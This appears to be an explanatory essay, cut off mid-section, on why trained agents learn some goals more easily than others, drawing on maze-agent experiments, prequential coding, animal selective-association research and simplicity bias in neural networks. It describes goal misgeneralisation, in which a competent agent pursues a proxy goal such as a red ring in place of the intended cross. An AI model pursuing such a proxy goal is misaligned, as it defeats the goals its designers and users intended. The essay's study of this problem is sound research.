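# Why some goals are easier for trained agents to acquire than others

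## What it means for a goal to be easy to learn

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Designers seldom write an agent's goal into it by hand. Instead, they train the agent by rewarding behaviour they like, and many small adjustments make that behaviour more frequent. Several different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so which one the agent acquires depends on which is easiest for it to learn. Psychologists found a version of this problem in animals long before anyone trained a program to run mazes. Rats connect a taste with illness after a single pairing, but they do not connect a light with illness under the same conditions.

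Suppose a designer trains an agent in a long series of small mazes, each containing one red cross, and rewards it for reaching the cross. After enough mazes, the agent goes straight there every time. It might be seeking red crosses, red things, crosses, or any object at all. All four goals lead to the same square in every training maze, so they earn the same reward, and more training of the same kind cannot reveal which one the agent has learned. Distinguishing them requires a different kind of maze, such as one with a blue cross and a red ring. An agent seeking crosses would go to the cross, one seeking red things would go to the ring, and one seeking red crosses would have no target. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses equally well.

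The designer presumably had one of the four goals in mind, and that is the intended goal. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns about the same reward during training.

Brown and Young (2026) ran almost exactly this experiment in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. The agent sees each eight-by-eight maze as an image and can move up, down, left or right. An episode is one attempt at one maze, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal object or has made 200 moves. Reaching the object earns +1, and every other move earns −0.1. An agent that reaches a red cross on its tenth move collects 1 − 9 × 0.1 = 0.1. This total depends on the length of the route, not on whether colour or shape guided the agent.

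### How training works

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Here the policy is a neural network: a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, which turns an input such as an image into an output such as a probability for each move. The weights start out more or less random and the outputs are useless. Training improves them step by step. A quantity called the loss measures how bad the outputs are. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program moves all the weights a little way in that direction. Then it repeats the procedure, often millions of times. In symbols,

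$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. This is gradient descent.

The loss is simplest when the network learns from labelled examples, where each input comes with the right answer. If the network gives that answer probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards 0. In reinforcement learning, the agent isn't given the right answer. It acts and receives a reward, perhaps many moves later, and the training program raises the probability of moves that led to more reward than usual and lowers the probability of the rest. A reward carries much less information than a label, because it measures how well the agent did without showing what it should have done. The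 agent's policy also determines what it experiences, so an agent that never enters a corridor will never collect the reward at the end of it, however large.

A feature is any property of the input that a network can compute and use, such as redness or a pair of crossing lines. When several features would lower the loss, which ones the network learns to use through gradient descent depends on its design, its starting weights, the size of the steps and the order of the examples. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit its training data. Every learner has some. Without any, an agent trained on red crosses would have no basis for choosing how to act when shown a blue one.

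Animals learn through conditioning how events are related. In classical conditioning, a cue such as a tone comes before an outcome such as food, whatever the animal does, and in time the animal responds to the tone. In operant conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal does, as when a rat presses a lever to get food. Very roughly, classical conditioning resembles learning from labelled examples, and operant conditioning resembles reinforcement learning.

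### Defining a goal by behaviour

An agent's goal can be defined as what its behaviour reliably brings about across situations, including situations unlike its training. This definition avoids the question of whether a network can "seek" anything, and it makes no claim about inner experience. It has to include situations unlike training because, if it covered only the red-cross mazes, there would be no fact about whether the agent's goal is redness or crosses.

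Brown and Young put such a definition into practice. For each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, they ran a trained agent through 100 mazes containing both objects and recorded how often it reached each one first and how often it reached neither before time ran out. The agents might have behaved erratically, since training had rewarded them for reaching one particular object and had left open how they would choose within unfamiliar pairs. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent and assumed that the odds of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. This is good evidence that these agents' choices were consistent enough to count as preferences.

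This kind of definition limits every claim about an agent's goal to the range of situations in which the agent has been tested. It also assumes that the agent is competent. If an agent keeps hitting walls in a new maze, it has failed to navigate, and its behaviour does not show what goal it has. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. For example, an agent meant to seek crosses might navigate past the blue cross to the red ring.

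### Ease as amount of experience

One rule can be called easier to learn than another if the learner, whether an animal or a network, needs less experience to acquire it.

In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed ranking associations by how much input an animal needs before it responds reliably. He called the scale preparedness. An open textbook chapter, *Biological Constraints on Learning*, describes its three regions: prepared associations, which an animal learns readily; unprepared ones, which take moderate effort; and contraprepared ones, which are nearly impossible to learn. The proposal was contentious because learning theorists had largely assumed that any cue could signal any outcome about equally well. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Seligman (1980) recalled his paper as an attack on the idea that animals are blank slates.

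Harris and Gallistel (2026), in *Information, certainty, and learning*, define the learning rate as one divided by the number of reinforcements before the response appears, so an animal that needs ten has a learning rate of a tenth. This rate depends on timing, specifically on the average interval between deliveries of food divided by the wait from cue to food. In pigeons, doubling this ratio roughly halves the number of cue-food pairings needed. Harris and Gallistel trained 14 groups of rats at ratios from 1.5 to 300 and found a similar but somewhat shallower relationship. A cue that takes twenty pairings in one laboratory may therefore be no harder to learn than one that takes ten in another, if the laboratories used different schedules.

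For networks, the closest counterpart is prequential coding, a technique from data compression theory. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied it to deep networks. In this scheme, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and the same list of inputs, but only the sender knows the right answers. She transmits them one at a time, in a code based on the network's current predictions, so that an answer with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. Better predictions therefore make the message shorter. After each answer, both parties train their networks on it in the same way. At the end, the receiver has all the answers and a trained network, even though the sender never transmitted the weights.

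The bits in that message must therefore have paid for two things: the rule the network learned, and whatever the rule still leaves unpredicted. To isolate the first, subtract what the same answers would have cost under the finished network:

$$L(\text{rule}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i(y_i \mid x_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{\text{final}}(y_i \mid x_i)} \right]$$

Here *xᵢ* is the *i*-th input, *yᵢ* is its correct answer, *pᵢ* is the network's prediction after training on only the earlier examples, and *p*_final is its prediction after training on all of them. The sum estimates the rule's description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the rule. Each term is an excess prediction error, so the sum also measures how slowly the network learned.

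In a hypothetical task, a network must name which of four corners holds a prize. Before training, it can only guess, so it gives the right corner probability 0.25, a loss of 2 bits. The task has two versions, one in which an easy rule picks out the corner and one in which a hard rule does. After training on either version, the network gives the right corner probability 0.87, a loss of 0.2 bits.

| Example | Easy rule: probability of right corner | Excess bits | Hard rule: probability of right corner | Excess bits |
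|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.0 | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| Sum | | **2.6** | | **4.7** |

Both networks end up predicting equally well, but the hard rule takes 2.1 more bits because its network's predictions stay poor for longer. A real measurement needs enough examples for learning to level off, usually far more than four. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) describe the sum as the area between the learning curve and its final level, and conclude that a simple rule is one a network learns quickly. To measure how many bits one feature alone takes, they train a network on data with all the other features randomly shuffled.

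It is less settled how well the sum measures description length. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recommends the method as a convenient, crude estimate but says it is not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has since supplied part of the missing justification. It proves that, for networks that fit their training answers almost perfectly, the expected value of the sum is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. An upper bound can be loose, so a large sum does not prove that a rule is complex. Using the sum to measure ease of learning, as this section does, does not depend on the theorem, because the sum directly measures how hard the rule is to learn.

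However, the sum measures how hard a goal is to learn for only one learner. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) study a closely related measure, which subtracts the finished network's error on fresh examples. They note that changing the training algorithm can change its value even when the data and starting weights stay the same. How easy a goal is to learn therefore always depends on the network and how it is trained, much as preparedness depends on the species.

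Seligman's count stops when the animal responds reliably, while the prequential sum covers the whole course of learning, so two rules that reach the same threshold on the same trial can have different sums. The sum also requires a right answer for every example. Reinforcement learning does not supply one, so researchers who study agents count episodes or moves instead, much as animal psychologists count trials.

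Some training examples are also more informative than others. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule if most of the candidate rules get that example wrong. For instance, if the reward is always at a lone red cross, even ten thousand mazes can't show whether colour or shape matters. A single maze with a blue cross, a red ring and a reward at the cross contradicts the red-seeking hypothesis, although gradient descent, which changes weights in small steps, may need many such mazes before the agent's behaviour changes. A fair comparison of two features must therefore hold their predictivity equal, meaning how reliably each one indicates the right answer in training.

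### Salience and selective association

Suppose that pigeons need ten pairings to learn that a light signals food and twenty to learn that a tone does. The light might be easier for pigeons to learn about whatever it signals, a property psychologists call salience. The corresponding property of a feature for a network is availability, which is how easily the network can extract and use the feature, apart from how well the feature predicts. Alternatively, the light's advantage might be specific to food, and vanish or reverse with another outcome. This is selective association, which depends on the combination of cue and outcome rather than on either alone.

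No amount of further work with food can decide between these explanations, because both predict ten and twenty. Keeping the light and changing the outcome is no better. If pigeons learn "light, then food" faster than "light, then shock", food may just be the more effective outcome for any cue. The experimenter has to cross two cues with two outcomes and fill in all four cells:

| Pairings needed (invented figures) | Food | Shock, if only salience differs | Shock, if association is selective |
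|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Tone | 20 | 30 | 15 |

If the light's advantage comes from salience, it should persist when shock replaces food, whereas under selective association the tone should gain the advantage. Weiss and Panlilio (2015), in *Hedonics and the “Selective Associations” Biological Constraint on Learning*, use a criterion for selective association that the psychologist Vincent LoLordo set in 1979. It requires that the outcome determine which cue gains more control over a response when the cues have equal opportunity to control it. Pigeons met this criterion in an experiment that LoLordo had published with Foree in 1973, where a light controlled more of their responding when they worked for food and a tone controlled more when they worked to avoid shock.

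The reversal matters because when the order of the cues flips, comparing differences and comparing ratios both show an interaction. In the salience column, the two methods can disagree. The tone takes fifteen more pairings than the light, compared with ten more with food, so someone comparing differences might report an interaction. But the tone takes twice as many pairings as the light in both cases, so someone comparing ratios would report none.

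The same test applies to artificial agents, but few experiments on them use the crossed design it requires. Brown and Young found that some features of a goal object, which they call salient, guided their agents more strongly than others. But every agent in their mazes learned to approach an object for the same reward, which fills only one column of the table. A designer could fill the other by also training agents to avoid an object that carries a penalty. If shape were easier to learn than colour for approach, and colour easier than shape for avoidance, ease of learning would depend on which feature was paired with which behaviour.

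## Selective associations in animals and how they evolve

The first convincing case of selective association came out of research on radiation. In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues exposed rats to low doses and found few effects, except that the rats drank less in the radiation chamber. The water there came in plastic bottles, while the bottles in their home cages, where they drank normally, were glass. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, recounts that the group suspected a difference in taste. When they flavoured the chamber's water with saccharin, drinking fell sharply. The rats were evidently avoiding a taste they had encountered around the time radiation made them ill. The group had yet to test whether a light or a noise would have the same effect as a taste.

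### The experiment of 1966

Taste and light are hard to compare fairly, because a rat tastes something only by licking it, while a light usually comes on regardless of what the rat does. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, removed this difference by having thirsty rats set off a light and a clicking noise whenever they licked flavoured water from a spout. Some rats then received an electric shock to the feet, while others received a toxin or a dose of X-rays to make them ill. After several such trials, Garcia and Koelling tested each cue alone, offering either flavoured water without the light and noise or unflavoured water with them.

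| Cue tested alone | After shock | After toxin or X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Light and noise | Rats avoided it | Little or no avoidance |
| Taste | Little or no avoidance | Rats avoided it |

Salience cannot produce this table. Suppose that each cue has a salience *s*, each outcome has an effectiveness *e*, and the strength of the aversion is their product. The two columns then require

$$s_{\text{taste}}\, e_{\text{illness}} > s_{\text{light}}\, e_{\text{illness}} \quad\text{and}\quad s_{\text{light}}\, e_{\text{shock}} > s_{\text{taste}}\, e_{\text{shock}}.$$

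Cancelling *e* from each inequality makes taste both more and less salient than light. Any formula in which more salience means more aversion leads to the same contradiction. An unlucky choice of flavour or lamp could not have caused the reversal either, because a stronger flavour would have strengthened the taste aversion in both columns.

Domjan points out that the table is symmetrical, so the result is equally good evidence of something special about lights, noises and pain, although textbooks usually present it as a fact about taste and illness. He also credits Garcia with the first convincing use of this crossed design. Earlier reports of limits on learning, such as Keller and Marian Breland's accounts of animals they had trained for shows, did not use one.

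Several journals rejected the paper. Seligman recalled that a leading learning theorist thought the findings about as likely as bird droppings in a cuckoo clock. Garcia's group repeated the experiment in 1968 with hungry rats and food pellets, using pellet size as the visual cue and flavour as the taste cue. Garcia reported in *Tilting at the Paper Mills of Academe* that shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, while illness made them avoid a particular flavour.

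### Learning or heightened attention

Neither of Garcia's crossed experiments had a control group. Every rat received the cues and the outcome together, so the results did not show how much a rat would have drunk without training, or whether the outcome had to follow the cue. In 1972 Domjan and Nancy Wilson repeated the crossed design and added a baseline group of rats injected with harmless saline instead of a toxin. This did not satisfy the critics, and Domjan later decided that their criticism had some merit.

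The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland explained the difficulty in 1976. Illness might make a rat warier of tastes for a while, and shock might make it warier of lights and noises, whether or not the rat had encountered them beforehand. This temporary rise in responsiveness is called sensitisation. A sensitised rat could avoid flavoured water without having connected the flavour with illness, and comparing it with rats that had received only saline would not reveal this.

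In 1981, Van Miller and Domjan reported that the effect was real. They first let rats drink from a spout that set off a noise or a light until the cue was familiar. After a shock, the rats could choose between a spout that triggered the noise and one that triggered the light, and they avoided whichever cue was new. They no longer did so if the test came five minutes after the shock. Lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, reduced their liking for a new sweet taste 35 minutes after the injection but not six hours after it. A third experiment tested both outcomes with both kinds of cue. Shock made rats warier of lights and noises but not of taste, and illness made them warier of taste but not of lights and noises. This is the same crossover as in 1966, but it appeared without any pairing of cue and outcome.

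Garcia took these results as further evidence of the same built-in bias in the rat's brain. They may be, but a bias in what rats notice while ill is different from a bias in what they learn. The two can be separated because the sensitisation fades within minutes or hours. It can explain the 1966 result only if the outcome of one trial affects how the rat responds to the cue on the next, or if the test comes soon after the last outcome. Miller and Domjan therefore gave each rat a single training trial and tested it five days later. They also gave every conditioned rat both shock and illness, so that the groups differed only in which of the two had followed the cue.

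| Day 1: cue, then outcome | Day 2 | Day 6: response to the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Light, then illness | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Light, then shock | Illness | Almost complete avoidance |
| Light, then saline | Saline | Baseline |
| Taste, then illness | Shock | Almost complete avoidance |
| Taste, then shock | Illness | No sign of learning |
| Taste, then saline | Saline | Baseline |

On the three days in between, the rats spent time in the apparatus without cues or outcomes, which removed any fear of the place itself. On day 6 they could drink from a spout that produced their cue or from one that gave plain water.

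The order of events further strengthens the result, because only the pairing on day 1 explains the behaviour of both groups. Rats in the first row had received a shock more recently than an illness, so any leftover sensitisation should have made them avoid the light, but they did not. Rats in the second row had most recently been ill, which should have made them wary of tastes, yet they avoided the light almost completely.

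Another possible explanation was that rats do connect light with illness but cannot express the connection by drinking less. In 1984 Miller delivered the taste through a tube in the mouth, used a burst of noise as the other cue, and recorded everything the rats did. Rats trained with shock froze at the noise but did not gape at the taste. Rats trained with illness gaped, shook their heads and wiped their chins at the taste, but did not freeze at the noise. Miller therefore found no hidden learning that connected taste with shock or noise with illness.

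Adult rats might instead have learned the bias, since every meal links tastes with later feelings in the gut, and a rat's skin is more often hurt by things it can see or hear. To test this, Domjan and his colleagues used pups too young to see or hear, and replaced the light with the feel of a smooth cardboard floor. Illness gave five-day-old pups an aversion to saccharin but not to cardboard, and shock did the reverse. One-day-old pups gave similar results. They had had little time to learn the bias, so they more likely inherited it.

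These controls are thorough, but most come from one laboratory. Domjan counts about three thousand published reports of taste aversion but fewer than a dozen papers on the full crossed effect. The empty cells in the six-group table also do not mean that the learning is impossible, because rats can learn to use a flavour to avoid shock under other conditions, although Garcia notes that they make better use of its smell than its taste. Seligman's scale allows for such slow learning, and an experiment with a single trial can show only that two of the four pairings take more than one trial to learn.

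### How reliability shapes what a species learns

An inherited bias towards linking taste with illness would help an animal that eats many foods, since bad food has a taste much more often than it comes with a flash of light. Differences between living species fit this kind of explanation. The biologist Gerald Carter (2016), in *“Prepared learning” in bats*, compares a bat that feeds largely from flowers, which stay in one place, with a bat that hunts moving insects. The flower bat can immediately learn where food is. But when the food's location kept changing and only the shape of an object marked it, flower bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85% of the time, and they lost the skill in a new room.

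The insect-eater learned in the opposite way. One bat accidentally slid into a round bowl of mealworms and afterwards kept returning to the bowl, even when it was empty. When the bat was offered the empty round bowl beside a square one holding about 250 live mealworms, it attacked the round bowl 20 times and the square one twice. Other researchers later found that four more bats of the same species readily learned shapes. But flower bats and insect-eaters differ in many ways besides diet, so comparing them cannot show which difference produced the bias.

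Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, produced such biases in the laboratory instead. Dunlap explained in an announcement by her university, UMSL (2014), that the key variable in their model is how reliably a stimulus and an action predict a consequence. The more reliable a connection has been over a population's history, the more readily its members should learn it.

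Dunlap and Stephens tested this on fruit flies choosing between two kinds of egg-laying site, which differed in colour and odour. The flies first met quinine, a bitter chemical, at one kind of site, and the experimenters favoured flies that avoided that kind when they later laid their eggs. Dunlap and Stephens created four experimental worlds, which differed in how well colour and odour predicted the bad site. In the first, odour always predicted it and colour was only half as reliable. In the second, these roles were reversed. Both cues were reliable in the third, and neither was in the fourth. According to Carter, ten populations evolved in each world for 40 generations. Separate populations matter because a single one could drift towards better odour learning by chance.

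A simplified calculation shows why selection should act on both cues at once. In this calculation, odour always identifies the safe site, while colour does so half the time, which is no better than chance. Each fly lays all its eggs at one site.

| What the fly learns from | Safe choices when colour is right | Safe choices when colour is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 50% | 50% | 50% |
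| Colour only | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both cues equally | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Odour only | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A fly that learns only from colour is no worse off for it, because it would be guessing anyway. But if a fly can learn from odour, also learning from colour makes it choose wrongly a quarter of the time, since the two cues conflict half the time. Selection in this world should therefore strengthen learning about odour and, once flies have it, weaken learning about colour.

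Flies whose ancestors had met reliable odours and unreliable colours became more sensitive to the pairing of quinine with odour and less sensitive to its pairing with colour. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the doctoral thesis in which the experiment first appeared, also reports that flies learned better about colours when their ancestors had met reliable colours. Because the experimenters set the reliabilities themselves, the difference in history must have caused the difference in learning.

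The experiment does not establish that the flies evolved a selective association in the strict sense. Quinine was the only outcome, so the flies might have become more responsive to odour whatever it signalled. A test with a second outcome, such as sugar, would show which change occurred. There is some reason to suspect the broader one. *Selection for associative learning of color stimuli reveals correlated evolution* (Liefting, Hoedjes and colleagues, 2018) reports that when small parasitic wasps were bred for learning about colours, their learning about other stimuli and with other rewards also changed. *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli* (Burns and Saltz, 2024), which compares two recently separated species of fruit fly, still describes it as an open question whether learning in each context can evolve separately.

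The laboratory worlds were also much simpler than any natural one, with two cues, fixed reliabilities and selection on the same choice generation after generation. In these worlds, a history of reliable cues was enough to produce a learning bias, which makes the usual explanation of the rat's bias plausible but does not prove it.

Such a bias need not require a separate learning mechanism for each danger. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* treats prepared learning as one way in which evolution tunes the settings of a shared associative mechanism. In a simple version of this idea, an association has a strength *V* between 0 and 1, and every pairing of cue *c* with outcome *o* closes part of the remaining gap:

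$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha_{co}\,(1 - V_{\text{old}}).$$

If α for taste and illness is 0.7, one pairing brings the association to 0.7. If α for light and illness is 0.01, reaching the same strength takes about 120 pairings. The two cases follow the same rule and differ only in the inherited value of α. Salience is the special case in which α is the product of one number for the cue and one for the outcome.

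The comparison with neural networks has a clear limit, because plain gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight and a network with random starting weights has no ancestors that encountered particular features together with particular rewards. The network's biases must therefore have other causes. The flies' forty generations of evolution are more like a long period of earlier training than like anything inside a new network.

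### Fear of snakes and spiders

In 1971 Seligman extended preparedness to human phobias. People often develop intense fears of snakes or heights but seldom of motorcycles, although motorcycles are now the more common danger in many places. Öhman and Mineka (2001), in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness*, developed the idea into a theory that people have a fear module, centred on a brain region called the amygdala. They propose that evolution tuned this module to respond to ancient threats automatically, with little influence from conscious belief. They expect that people can learn other fears too, but less easily or less lastingly.

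Some of their evidence comes from the content of phobias. In three studies, raters took the things that phobic patients feared and scored, from 1 to 5, how dangerous each would have been to people before modern technology. Among 69 patients in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland, most phobias scored 4 or 5. A fourth study used a different method and reached somewhat different conclusions. Even if every phobia matched an ancient danger, that would reveal little about ease of learning, because patients may have acquired their fears from relatives or from stories, which mention snakes much more often than motorcycles.

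In the 1970s, the psychologist Arne Öhman began using conditioning experiments to test the theory. *Venomous snakes elicit stronger fear than nonvenomous ones* describes the usual procedure. Volunteers look at pictures of snakes and spiders, or of flowers and mushrooms, and a mild electric shock follows some of the pictures. Electrodes record skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. The experimenters compare responses to the pictures that came with a shock and to similar pictures that did not. Then they stop the shocks and observe how long the difference lasts, which tests the durability of the association rather than the speed of learning. Psychologists call the fading of a learned response once the shocks stop extinction, and the theory predicts slower extinction for snakes than for flowers.

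In 2018 Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of this kind. Only 10 of the 27 tests gave statistically significant support for the prediction. The reviewers concluded that the effect replicates poorly and suggested that journals' preference for positive findings might explain the early successes.

Counting results in this way can mislead, because a study with too few participants will often miss an effect that exists. Del Giudice, in *Åhs et al.’s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, rechecked the original papers. He removed one experiment that had not included the crucial test and reclassified another as positive, which made the count 11 out of 26. All eight of the usable tests published between 1975 and 1981, most of them from Öhman's circle, were positive, compared with three of the eighteen published afterwards.

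Del Giudice then examined the distribution of the significant p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there is no effect, and cluster near 0 if there is one. They clustered near 0, so selective publication alone is unlikely to account for them. But the effect is small, and by his rough estimate explains about 3.5% of the relevant variation in skin response, or 1.2% without the studies from Öhman's group. Detecting an effect of the smaller size four times out of five would take between 100 and 230 participants, depending on how closely each person's responses to the two kinds of picture agree, and the median study had 54. Del Giudice concludes that the data tentatively support preparedness but that it may be too weak to explain phobias.

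It is also uncertain whether ancient danger is the relevant property. Learned associations between pictures of baby faces and shock have been similarly persistent, which suggests that people may hold on to associations with anything important to them.

Experiments on monkeys give clearer evidence because the experimenters controlled what the animals had seen since birth. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory learned to fear snakes by watching wild-born monkeys react to them with alarm, and the fear was as strong three months later, according to In-Mind's *Origins of Common Fears*. In experiments published in 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka tested whether monkeys could learn to fear any object this way. They edited videotapes so that a frightened monkey appeared to be reacting to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, while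 those that watched the flower version became afraid of neither flowers nor snakes.

Cook and Mineka also used the videotaped snakes and flowers as signals in a task with food rewards, and monkeys learned it at about the same rate with either. Snakes were therefore not simply easier to see or remember. The evidence is weaker than Garcia and Koelling's because monkeys did not learn better with flowers than with snakes in either task, and the food task might have been too insensitive to reveal a small difference in salience. Still, it is much harder to dismiss than the human skin-conductance studies, and it concerns how readily a fear forms as well as how long it lasts.

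### Cues for old goals and the origin of new ones

In almost all these experiments, the animals already had the relevant goal. Rats avoid pain and illness without training, and the flies already avoided quinine. Training taught them which cue signalled the outcome. This is different from acquiring a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. An untrained agent in a maze has no tendency to approach anything, so training has to produce all of its goal-seeking behaviour. Selective associations are therefore good evidence that how easily an animal learns can depend on which cue is paired with which outcome, but weaker evidence about which final goals are easy to create.

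Taste aversion comes closest to being an exception. Garcia argues that a flavour that precedes shock becomes a sign of shock, whereas a flavour that precedes illness becomes unpleasant in itself, and the rat gapes and retches at it. Seligman developed this kind of aversion to béarnaise sauce after eating it one evening in 1966 and becoming violently sick about six hours later. He soon learned that a stomach flu was going around, but the sauce still tasted foul to him 13 years on. If he had disliked it only as a warning of illness, learning about the flu should have ended the dislike. His aversion was more like a new final goal of avoiding the sauce, even though it grew out of an old dislike of being sick.

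An animal can inherit a goal and still learn how to reach it. Paul Rozin and James Kalat's 1971 review, *Specific hungers and poison avoidance as adaptive specializations of learning*, examines one example, the hunger for particular nutrients. A rat short of sodium prefers salty food or water almost as soon as it tastes it, before it has had any chance to discover that salt relieves the deficiency. This appetite is largely unlearned, though the rat can learn from experience where to find salt.

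Rats short of thiamine, a B vitamin, also end up eating what they need. Rozin and Kalat argued that this behavior, long thought to reflect the same kind of appetite, is mostly learned. The deficient diet makes the rat feel ill, so the rat comes to avoid that food much as it would poison and turns to unfamiliar foods. If one of these brings recovery, the rat learns to prefer it. The general mechanism for avoiding bad food can therefore explain the behavior without a separate appetite for thiamine.

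Someone who watched the rats only when suitable food was available might think both groups had the same sort of goal, one for sodium and the other for thiamine. In 1967, Garcia and his colleagues separated the taste from the vitamin by letting thiamine-deprived rats drink water sweetened with saccharin and then injecting them with thiamine. The rats went on to drink more of the sweet water, even though it contained no thiamine.

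## Why networks favour simple functions before training begins

A network's design makes some functions much more likely than others when its starting weights are random, before any training. In most common designs, the likely functions are the simple ones.

### From weights to functions

Each setting of a network's weights makes it compute one function, which assigns an output to every possible input. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call this mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. Many settings of the weights produce the same function. If the outputs are yes-or-no answers, for example, slightly changing one weight usually changes none of them. Each function therefore occupies a region in the space of possible weights, and its probability under random weights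 is the share of the space that the region fills.

A single unit with two binary inputs shows how unequal these shares can be. The unit outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b > 0$ and 0 otherwise, with $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ each drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. There are four input patterns and so 2⁴ = 16 possible functions, two of which are constant. A function picked uniformly from the sixteen would be constant with probability 1/8, but the random unit computes a constant function with probability 13/24. This is because when $b$ is negative, the output is always 0 more than half the time, and a positive $b$ likewise favours an output that is always 1. The unit computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1, with probability just 1/48, because $b$ must be negative and outweigh each weight alone but not both together.

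This unit is too small to compute every function of its inputs, which accounts for some of the imbalance. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a larger network that could express almost every function of its inputs. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. Each hidden unit passed its weighted sum through an activation function called the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Seven binary inputs give 2⁷ = 128 patterns, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A function drawn uniformly at random from these would be constant with probability 2/2¹²⁸, about 6 × 10⁻³⁹.

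Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. When they ranked the functions by frequency, a formula with no adjustable constants fitted the curve:

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r},$$

where *r* is a function's rank. The most common function should thus appear about once in 89 draws and the tenth about once in 890. All the common functions had low complexity, and no function is simpler than a constant. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. The formula's reach across all 2¹²⁸ functions is an extrapolation, though, since ten billion draws can reveal only the most common ones.

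### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and estimated how far a standard compression method, Lempel-Ziv, could shorten it. They then applied a general bound from algorithmic information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}.$$

Here *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights produce the function *f*, and K̃(*f*) is the estimated complexity of *f* in bits. This estimate replaces Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces *f*, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network's design but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound on *P*(*f*) by a factor of about a thousand.

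The ceiling follows from a coding argument. As in prequential coding, a function with probability *P*(*f*) can have a codeword of about log₂(1/*P*(*f*)) bits. Anyone who knows the network's design can work out the probabilities and decode the word, so the design and the codeword together describe *f*. The shortest description can be no longer than this one:

$$K(f) \le \log_2 \frac{1}{P(f)} + c,$$

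where *c* is the number of bits needed to state the design. Rearranging gives $P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+c}$. A complex function cannot be common, because its short codeword would then give it a short description. The argument is informative only when *c* is small beside *K*(*f*), which is easier to satisfy for large functions than for strings of 128 bits.

The bound is also one-sided, so it allows a simple function to be rare. Even a network that produced all 2¹²⁸ functions equally often would satisfy it. The evidence that real networks are biased therefore comes from the sampling, and the theorem explains why any strong bias must favour simple functions.

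### Separating the network from the data

If the patterns in real data are mostly simple, this bias could explain why large networks often predict new cases well even when they have enough weights to memorise their training data. But researchers had been unable to vary the bias much, so some other property of networks might have been the cause. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied it by replacing the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function. In a deep tanh network, how often each function appears before training depends on σ, the spread of the random starting weights. At σ = 1, their ten-layer network favoured simple functions about as much as a ReLU network does, but at σ = 8 the bias was much weaker.

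They separated the network's contribution from that of the data with Bayes' rule:

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}.$$

*S* is the set of training examples. The prior *P*(*f*) is the function's probability before training and depends only on the network. The likelihood *P*(*S*|*f*) depends only on the data, and is 1 if *f* gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. *P*(*S*) is the probability that random weights fit the examples. If two functions both fit, their likelihoods are equal and *P*(*S*) cancels:

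$$\frac{P(f_1 \mid S)}{P(f_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(f_1)}{P(f_2)}.$$

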